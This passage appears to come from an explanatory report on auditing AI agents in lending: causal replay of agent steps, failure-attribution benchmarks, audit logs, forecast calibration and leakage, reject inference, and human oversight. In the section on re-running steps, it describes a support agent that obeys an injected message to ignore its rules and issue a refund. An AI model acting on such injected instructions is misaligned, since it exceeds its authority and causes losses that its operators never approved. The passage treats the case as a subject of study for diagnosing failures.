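| Derive | The summary at step 5 is a shortened version of the file and the statements | Check that one text is a reworking of the other |
| Trigger, depend on | Without the note, the agent would have checked the address | Usually, change the note and run the agent again |
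| Use, generate, update | The request at step 2 generated the credit file | Usually, read the log |

The graph separates evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it. The memory note influenced the refusal, but it isn't evidence that the applicant missed a payment. An agent can also cite a document that supports its conclusion but played no part in reaching it. A reviewer who looks only at the supporting evidence can check whether each claim has a source, but can't reconstruct the run, because very different runs can rest on the same evidence.

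Links also differ in reliability. Software can log that step 5 sent the summary, but no log entry can show whether the decision agent would have approved the loan without the word "confirmed", so someone has to judge that afterwards. The least reliable links are those based on the agent's own account, since a model's written reasoning may leave out a decisive factor.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and identified three gaps. Few systems combine fine-grained tracing with several uses, such as checking claims, debugging and blocking unsafe actions. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain. Descriptions of tracing systems rarely mention protection against tampering, so trusting a trace means trusting whoever holds it. The researchers found these works by following citations from 15 starting papers, and no second person independently checked their classifications,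 so the gaps may not hold for the whole field.

### Testing a step by running it again

The direct way to find out whether a step caused an outcome is to change that step and run the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, chooses to comply, pays the customer and sends a courteous message. The payment is the wrong step to blame, because the agent had already chosen to make it one step earlier.

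Shah's software keeps everything before the tested step as it was, has the model choose that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. Because the model's choices involve chance, the software repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the original one. But the model also chooses every later step again, including the one that decides the refund. Choosing an irrelevant early step again can therefore seem to prevent the refund.

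#### Example – four steps with a known cause

Mahale constructed a chain in which this problem is easy to see. Each of the first three steps produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. Steps 1 and 3 have no connection to the outcome. Step 2, a retrieval, is the decisive one. Step 4, a tool call, copies the value from step 2 with a probability of 90% and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

y = 0.5 × (step 2) + 0.5 × (step 4)

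In the recorded run the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y was 1. The effect of a step is the average outcome after redrawing it, minus the recorded outcome. Its size depends on what the later steps do:

- With fresh randomness, every later step makes a new random draw. Mahale calls the result the marginal total effect.
- With the original randomness, every later step reuses its random draw from the recorded run but can still respond to the change. This gives the common-random-numbers total effect.
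- With later actions fixed, every later step repeats exactly what it did. This gives the direct effect.

| Step | Role | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Tool call that acts on step 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, which comes out as 0 half the time. The average outcome falls to 0.5, as it does when the reviewer redraws only step 2. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so no cutoff on effect size can separate the irrelevant step from the decisive one.

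With the original randomness, redrawing step 1 changes nothing else, so its effect is 0. Redrawing step 2 gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and step 4 copies it each time, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. The direct effect of step 2 is −0.25, because step 4 stays at 1. The remaining −0.25 reaches the outcome through step 4.

However, a step with zero effect may still have been decisive. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses the value from step 2 instead of copying it. If the reviewer reuses that random draw, step 4 reverses every new value too. The outcome is then 0.5 whether step 2 produces 1 or 0, so step 2, the decisive step, has an effect of exactly 0, although its direct effect is still 0.25 in size. More re-runs would not change this. The effects cancel because the outcome gives steps 2 and 4 equal weight, and Mahale found no cancellation at any of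 the unequal weights tested.

The record therefore has to include the random draws. Without them, a reviewer can't calculate the effect with the original randomness, or tell whether a zero effect means that the step did nothing or that two effects cancelled out.

This chain was constructed, not taken from a deployed system. Mahale has designed an experiment to compare ordinary monitoring records with measured causes in a live system, but has not run it. How often such cancellations happen in practice is unknown.

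#### Different questions and shared responsibility

Shah handles fresh randomness differently, by choosing the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. In 60 runs of the four-step chain, this rule chose step 4 every time, while step 2 had the largest effect with the original randomness in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible. Shah's rule finds the last point at which a new choice could have changed the outcome, and Mahale's measure finds the step whose own action made the difference. A lender that reports "the responsible step" should say which it means.

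A reviewer cannot measure a step's effect by redrawing it if it always gives the same result. The scoring service at step 6 returns 0.190 on every attempt, so its measured effect is zero even though it determines the refusal. For such a step, the reviewer has to substitute a different value. The data at step 2 is also fixed, so the reviewer would substitute a credit file without the missed payment.

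Sometimes two steps share the responsibility. Suppose a run fails only if both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing one and keeping the other cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step appears to account for 0.70. But redrawing both cuts the rate only to 9%, a total of 0.91, so the separate effects add up to too much. The Shapley method averages each step's effect over both situations:

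(0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

The 0.21 is a step's effect when the other step has been redrawn (0.30 − 0.09). The two shares now add up to 0.91. In a test with the same total, Shah's software estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45.

### What the lender has to save

A text log is rarely enough for these tests. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services make snapshots of the environment and random seeds necessary. A reviewer also can't resend the refusal letter every time a test is run, so the tests need simulated tools. Shah's method has so far been run only with simulated tools.

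Even a snapshot can be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored and continued each state five times. The five continuations always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

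The final grades were the same in every case, so a check of outcomes alone would have missed the fault. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, whose output can also vary between runs. The lender should therefore compare a restored run with the original before drawing conclusions from any changed run.

Reusing random draws is also harder with a real language model. After the reviewer changes a step, the later steps receive different text, so the model gives each token a slightly different probability, and the same random number may pick another token for no meaningful reason. Mahale simulated this using artificial probabilities rather than a language model, with 18% of the probability moved between tokens. Reusing the random number picked the same token in 63% of draws at best and 0.4% at worst, depending largely on vocabulary size. A method that uses both sets of probabilities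 when drawing picked the same token in 82% of draws throughout, but it needs one extra model calculation per step.

Most monitoring tools already provide records that let a reviewer put the steps in order. Mahale's proposed specification distinguishes these from records that let a reviewer change one step while keeping the original randomness in the others. The EU's AI Act does not require records of this second kind.

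### How well models find the faulty step

Repeating a failed run takes time and is sometimes impossible, so many researchers instead have a language model read the run's log and identify the faulty step. They usually ask it to find the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieved a table of films at step 12 and another compared it with a second ranking at step 16. At step 19, the system reported that five films appeared in both. The correct number was six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison had left it out, so the decisive error was at step 16.

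That run comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive error. According to Shah, the best accuracy in identifying the exact step was about 14% when the benchmark launched; Mahale describes this figure as an average over four test settings. Scores have since risen. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models correctly identified the exact step in 43–52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and 25–39% of long runs, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have included only 28 long runs, so the differences between models are uncertain.

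Methods that first map how information passed between steps get better results. DeFA does this, then traces each suspected error forwards and backwards before choosing one. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also look for loops in which agents repeat an attempt without progress. They report beating the previous best by 4.40 percentage points on the short runs and 3.45 on the long ones.

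A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed runs with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers created each one by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on such runs to rank steps by their words and word fragments, and tested the same approach on naturally occurring failures.

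| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | DeFA | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, all 6,257 text runs | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | RecordRoute | 27.1% |

Scores on inserted errors are probably higher than they would be on real failures. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple word-based classifier on two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. It found 100% of the errors in one system and 95% in the other, although it processed each step's reasoning without any of the earlier steps. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

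RecordRoute also relies on wording, so it may benefit from similar clues. Its decline on natural failures probably also has other causes, since those runs average 27 candidate steps, compared with 6 in Who&When Pro, and there are far fewer of them to learn from.

Models may contain more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a small Qwen model, and none got the right step in more than 14% of short runs. A classifier trained on the model's internal values found it in 48%. The classifier had learned from labelled runs, which the prompted model had not, so the comparison somewhat overstates how often the model could have given the right answer.

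Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to relying on methods that use only a finished log, because such methods can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. The memory note might appear in every mistaken refusal because the agent reads it in every case. They argue that a causal claim should rest on a test in which the agent continues from the same state with only the suspected cause changed, or on a method validated against such tests.

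This seems right for a disputed refusal, but a reviewer can still use the log to decide where to start. On Who&When, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the decisive error in 72% of runs. A reviewer could have a model pick a few steps and then re-run only those.

### On whose behalf an agent acted

A reviewer who has found the responsible step still needs to know who was responsible for it. If the agents log in with the head of credit risk's account, the record will show that person requesting 5,200 credit files and sending every letter. It won't show which agent acted or whether the person had authorised the action.

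Under explicit delegation, an agent has its own identity and a credential that states who it acts for, what it may do and until when. The lender's intake agent might be allowed to request credit files until 31 December 2026 but not to change the cutoff. When the intake agent hands over to the decision agent, the decision agent should receive its own credential, limited to requesting a score and sending the result. The lender can then use the log to trace each action back through both agents to approval 112.

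The receiving organisation also has to know that the credential is genuine. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests cryptographically so that a website can check where they came from. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't establish that the user wanted that request. Identities are also hard to manage when software creates agents for a single task, copies them and deletes them soon afterwards. Such agents need temporary credentials, and the log should record which agent created each one.

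### Joining the logs of several organisations

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies three ways in which agents disrupt ordinary decision records. They spread the decision over many steps, spread the evidence over many systems, and make it unclear who is responsible. Solozobov compared four types of system on paper and judged that a fixed set of rules could fill five of the six groups of fields in the Decision Event Schema, while a system of agents could not completely fill any. The problems are worst when agents delegate work to another company's service, because each company sees only its own part.

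Suppose the credit agency also uses an agent, which searches a phone company's accounts when the lender asks for a file. An investigator can join the lender's, the agency's and the phone company's logs if every request includes the record number of the action that caused it.

| Record | Organisation | What happened | Caused by | Acting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Lender | The intake agent requested a credit file | L1, the agent's plan | Head of credit risk |
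| A7 | Credit agency | The file agent received the request | L2 | Lender |
| A8 | Credit agency | It searched by name and date of birth | A7 | Lender |
| P3 | Phone company | The accounts service returned one overdue account | A8 | Credit agency |

A reviewer can follow these numbers from the refusal to the search that omitted the address. If the agency had not stored "L2", the reviewer would have to match the two logs by time instead. Each organisation should also store a hash of every message it sends and receives. If the lender's hash of the reply differs from the agency's, one of them has altered its copy or the message changed on the way.

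Mahale notes that the AI Act's duty to keep logs covers only logs under an organisation's control, so the law doesn't require any single organisation to assemble or hold the whole chain. The lender therefore has to agree with its suppliers in advance on which numbers to pass along, how long to keep the records and who may see them.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among its ten principles for managing agents. Authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering. When several agents work together,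 the operator of the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the records coherent across organisations.

That last rule is clear when the lender coordinates everything, but it is less clear here because the agency runs its own agent and decides whom to ask. The call to log influence is also harder to meet than the others. Software can record that the agent read the memory note at step 3, but only re-running the agent without the note can show whether it would still have checked the address.

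## Checking forecasts against what happened

A lender can account for every step behind a forecast of 0.190 and still not know whether 0.190 was a good estimate. To find out, it has to compare its forecasts with what borrowers later did. It can do this only if it has recorded four things:

- a precise question, such as whether the borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years of getting the loan
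- a probability, because nobody can compare "fairly risky" with a default rate
- a timestamp from before the outcome, preferably one that an outside party can confirm
- a rule for settling the question, which also covers awkward cases such as a borrower who dies or renegotiates the loan.

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives an example from weather. Whether NASA's GISTEMP data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record is a better question than the vague "Will 2027 be especially hot?" because it names the data that will settle it. The rule for settling the question also has to stay the same. If a lender changes its definition of default from 90 days overdue to 60 after making its forecasts, more loans will count as defaults, and forecasts that were accurate under the old definition will look too low.

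### Scoring and calibration

The most common measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Here are four loans the lender made.

| Loan | Forecast of default | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | Repaid | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.10 | Repaid | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.15 | Defaulted | 0.7225 |
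| D | 0.17 | Repaid | 0.0289 |

The average is 0.191. Forecasting 0.10 for every loan would have scored 0.210, and forecasting 0.50 would have scored 0.250. But nearly all of the total comes from loan C, so four loans are far too few to show that the model is better than a constant forecast.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

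The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when p equals q. If q is 0.19, the best possible expected score is 0.154, and a forecast of 0.10 raises the expected score to 0.162.

Suppose the lender had approved the applicant who scored 0.190. That applicant's outcome alone couldn't show whether the forecast was right. A forecast of 0.19 means that about 19 in 100 such borrowers will default, and this applicant could be one of them. The Brier score would be a poor 0.656 if the applicant defaulted and a good 0.036 if the applicant repaid.

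The lender needs many similar loans to test the forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability near p happen in about a fraction p of cases. If 0.19 is correct, a group of 100 such loans will usually contain between 11 and 27 defaults. A true rate of 0.14 would produce about 14, so 100 loans are too few to reliably tell the two rates apart. With 1,000 loans the usual range is 166 to 214, so 140 defaults would be strong evidence that the forecast was too high.

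These ranges assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the lender has less evidence than the same number of independent loans would provide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a similar difficulty with forecasts of AI progress. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. They had underestimated AI in earlier years too, but advances in AI are correlated, so some experts would count these underestimates as one large error.

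A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone else gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five favourites won instead of one in ten, but knows much more and gets a better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

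Brier scores, where lower is better, can also mislead because they depend on how often the event happens as well as on the forecaster's skill. A forecaster who always predicts the average rate scores 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time and 0.25 on events that happen half the time. A lender with safe customers will therefore score better than one with risky customers, even if its model is no more skilful. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

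### Why tests on past events mislead

Outcomes can take two years to arrive, so developers often run a backtest, in which a system is meant to forecast past events using only earlier information. Later information can easily leak in. A lender can prevent one kind of leak by storing features as they stood at the time of each forecast, but financial databases often don't keep the original values. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many data providers no longer report the original figures.

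Language models are harder to test because they learn from huge collections of text and often search the web. Even the choice of questions can give away answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that, for reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another needed no real forecasting.

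Search engines are a larger source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each of 393 settled questions opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. For 71% of questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer. Results from DuckDuckGo were worse, at 81% and 55%.

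The leaks had ordinary causes. A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. A sidebar on a 2016 article answered the question by mentioning a launch in December 2023. Some pages also carried the wrong date, so checking the stated date again wouldn't have caught those.

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had a language model answer 93 questions for which they had found a page that gave away the answer. With no search results, its Brier score was 0.244, barely better than answering 50% every time. It scored 0.242 with pages that had no leaks and 0.108 with pages that had strong leaks. The improvement would be smaller across all questions, since many have no page that gives away the answer. The same model also judged which pages leaked, and its ratings exactly matched people's in 76% of a sample, so the percentages are approximate.

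Even with search turned off, a model's training data may contain the outcome. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

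A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, on the theory that a drop afterwards reveals memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison with five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the answers, but four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about events close to its cutoff, so its scores fall for later events even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

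A partial leak of the outcome can produce most of the false improvement in score that a full leak would. Suppose that, without a leak, a model would have given an event that happened a probability of 0.40, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a partial leak moves the forecast halfway to 1, the forecast becomes 0.70 and the score falls to 0.09. A full leak could lower the score to 0, so the partial leak produces 75% of the possible improvement.

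Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. An analyst can check whether performance drops suddenly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. Both methods depend on assumptions about how performance without leakage changes over time, so it is safer to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answer.

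### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, checks forecasts against actual outcomes. Its questions are only about events that haven't happened yet, and it compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the rest from sources such as economic databases.

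In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. By July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from Cassi AI.

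Cassi's system also ranked higher on the market questions, which come from prediction platforms. ForecastBench now converts difficulty-adjusted Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50, as Epoch AI explains, corresponds to an uninformed guess. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), gives the scores on 11 August 2026 as 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

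The comparison is weaker than it appears from those figures. The superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled. The AI systems later answered different questions. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Entrants can also see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculates that someone who submitted that price every time would score 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts.

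A lender can run the same kind of check. If its model uses a credit agency's score, the lender should compare the model's forecasts with forecasts based on that score alone. Otherwise it may attribute accuracy to its own model that comes from the agency's score.

A system can also rank highly through luck. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that, in 2023, assumes one party will win the 2024 US presidential election and bases every later forecast on that assumption. Half the time, it will beat a more careful system by a wide margin. Testing a system in several separate periods makes such luck less likely to last.

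AI systems and people also perform similarly in contests on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, although the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the newest comparison, from 1 December. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

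These results don't carry over directly to lending. They mostly concern public events over a few months, while a loan forecast concerns one private person over two years. A loan forecast is also conditional, because the lender wants to know whether the applicant would repay if given the loan. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test the Institute ran about a year earlier.

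### When outcomes arrive late

A loan made on 3 March 2026 won't have a final outcome until March 2028, so the lender can't measure the model's accuracy yet. In the meantime it can watch for drift, which is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and outcome, that makes the model less accurate. For example, it can check whether applicants still resemble the people whose loans it used to build the model.

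Credit-scoring teams commonly use the population stability index (PSI). They divide applicants into groups and calculate

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is a group's share of applicants when the lender built the model, a is its share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups.

| Missed payments | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
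| One | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Two or more | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

The total is 0.177. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. This lender's total falls between the two, so it should investigate. The thresholds are conventions, and the total doesn't measure how much worse the forecasts have become. For example, a new advertising campaign could bring in riskier applicants whom the model still scores correctly.

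The index does not detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, the model scores applicants with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30 and no missed payments at 0.125. If layoffs raise their true default rate to 0.20, the lender should refuse them under its own cutoff of 0.18. But their ratios and payment histories at application are the same as before, so the index stays at zero.

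It can also miss a fault that affects a few people badly. The credit agency's faulty matching job added missed payments to 310 of the lender's 5,200 applications. If none of the 310 people had other missed payments, and the shares otherwise matched the "then" column, the index would be only about 0.02.

Data on borrowers' first repayments can fill part of the gap. A missed first instalment gives the lender useful evidence almost two years before the final outcome. Such signals are less reliable than the outcome, so the lender should check how well they predicted default in the past before relying on them or letting a drift alarm stop lending automatically.

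### Refused applicants have no outcome

Selective labels distort testing as well as retraining. The lender refuses every applicant whose forecast is above 0.18. Its forecasts may prove well calibrated up to that point, but even after two years it has no loans to check a forecast of 0.190 against.

Lenders often use reject inference to estimate the missing outcomes for refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists the main approaches as filling in outcomes by augmenting the data, giving some accepted applicants more weight, or extrapolating from accepted applicants to refused ones. But refused applicants may differ from accepted ones in ways the data don't show. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites 2004 tests by Crook and Banasik, which found that the necessary assumption held only under narrow conditions.

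*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) points out that models built from decision trees can't extrapolate beyond the range of values seen among accepted applicants. It suggests estimating outcomes for refused applicants with logistic regression, the type of equation the lender uses, and keeping only the highest and lowest estimates, where the model is most confident. Logistic regression can produce an estimate for any applicant, but the lender still has no outcomes for refused applicants to check it against.

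Another approach uses disagreement between decision-makers. If similar applicants go to two loan officers, and one is more lenient, the lenient officer's loans show whether some applicants the strict officer would have refused repaid. The hypothetical lender can't use this approach, because its software applies one rule to everyone.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that the strongest test uses a sample of both people the lender would accept and people it would refuse, with real outcomes for both. To get this sample, the lender has to approve some randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse.

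#### Example – 200 random approvals

The cutoff of 0.18 implies that the lender loses about 4.56 times as much on a default as it gains on a good loan. At a true default probability of 0.19, the average result of a loan, measured in gains on good loans, is

0.81 − 0.19 × 4.56 ≈ −0.056

Approving 200 such applicants would cost about as much as the lender earns on 11 good loans. If the forecast is right, between 27 and 49 of the 200 applicants will probably default. A result well outside that range would show that the lender's forecasts near the cutoff are wrong.

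Applicants with a forecast of 0.40 are much more expensive to test, because 200 approvals would cost as much as about 244 good loans earn. More of these applicants would also end up with debts they can't repay. The lender should therefore concentrate random approvals just above the cutoff and mark them in the decision record, so a reviewer doesn't mistake them for errors or favours.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

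If a lender uses its forecast of default risk to set the interest rate, a higher forecast means larger instalments and more defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when an organisation keeps retraining its model on the results.

Suppose that, for a group of similar borrowers,

actual default rate = 0.10 + 0.4 × forecast

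The lender first forecasts a default probability of 0.10, and 14% of borrowers default. It concludes that the forecast was too low and retrains its model, which raises the interest rate.

| Round | Forecast | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.162 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.165 |
| Eventually | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The process settles where the forecast equals the share of loans that default, at 0.10 / 0.6, or 0.167. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that the forecast is accurate about the outcomes that follow from acting on it. Of every 1,000 loans, 167 now default. If the lender had kept charging the rate for a forecast of 0.10, 140 would have defaulted, and if it had charged the rate for a forecast of zero, 100 would have.

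Retraining settles here because the effect is fairly weak. The multiplier is 0.4, so each round removes 60% of the remaining gap. If it were 1.2, each change would be larger than the last, until everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under certain conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that it can also converge when the model's influence is strong, if the data contain a nonzero "stable signal" and the training method suitably restrains the model.

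Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error after allowing for its own influence. In the example, the stable forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.139. A forecast of zero is wrong by 10 percentage points but scores better, at 0.100, because fewer borrowers default and their behaviour is easier to predict. The lender shouldn't publish false forecasts to get the better score, but it can change the rule that turns forecasts into interest rates.

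A calibration check can't reveal any of this, since the final forecast passes it perfectly. In the early rounds, rising defaults look like ordinary drift, and the usual remedy is retraining, which here raises defaults further. To measure the effect, the lender could give randomly chosen borrowers the interest rate for a forecast of 0.10. Of these borrowers, 14.0% should then default, compared with 16.7% of the others. The lender would need roughly 2,900 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

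### Model-risk guidance for US banks

US banks already have a framework for many of these checks. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, which includes examining its design, assumptions and data. The bank then compares the model's output with real outcomes, a step called outcomes analysis, and monitors whether changes in customers, products or markets have made the model less reliable.

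The bank sets its own performance thresholds. For example, it might decide to investigate if more than 20% of borrowers with forecasts between 0.15 and 0.18 default. If errors are large or persistent, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. The same principles apply to a model from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

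The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. This flexibility makes sense because the checks depend heavily on the type of loan, but it also lets a bank choose thresholds that its model will rarely breach.

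The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples include losses and errors in financial statements. A bank that refuses an applicant who would have repaid forgoes a profit but records no loss, and it has no repayment outcome to analyse. It could get some of the missing evidence by approving random applicants near the cutoff.

The guidance covers statistical models and non-generative AI, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The lender's equation would probably count as a model if a bank used it, because the lender estimated its numbers from past loans. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, so it would not cover a language model that reads bank statements. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such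 tools. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask the public for information on how banks use AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

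## Human review and override

When a check against outcomes or an applicant's complaint suggests that some refusals are wrong, someone has to be able to change them. Suppose the lender hires loan officers to review its software's refusals and lets them override a refusal by approving the loan. This reduces errors only if the officers overturn more wrong refusals than right ones.

### Forms of oversight

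*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements, which differ in how close the person is to each decision.

| Form | What it would mean for the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An officer approves or overturns every refusal before the letter goes out | At five minutes a case, 1,000 refusals take 83 hours |
| On the loop | An officer monitors the system and steps in on exceptions | Nobody looks at mistakes that don't stand out |
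| Over the loop | A manager sets the objectives and reviews overall results | By the time a pattern appears, the applicants have already had their refusals |

The forms can be combined. The lender could have an officer approve every refusal of a large loan and review only unusual refusals of small ones, and have a manager check the totals each month.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of ambition for oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to spot bad output while the system appears to be working. Synergy requires the person and the system to perform better together than either does alone.

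### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: the officer can change the result. If the refusal letter goes out one second after the decision, or managers ignore overrides, the officer has only what the paper calls a "pseudo-option".
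- Epistemic access: the officer knows enough to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. For the disputed refusal, that includes the address on the phone company's list as well as the score.
- Self-control: the officer can decide freely and act on the decision. Exhaustion or very monotonous work can undermine this.
- Fitting intentions: the officer wants to reduce the risks. An officer whose bonus depends on having few defaults has a reason to leave every refusal in place.

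In their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. An officer who cannot change a refusal is therefore not an effective overseer and is not morally responsible for the refusal. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

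A measure can help with one condition and harm another. Making officers answer for their decisions may keep them attentive, but an officer who has to file a report after every override may let the system's mistake stand to avoid writing one.

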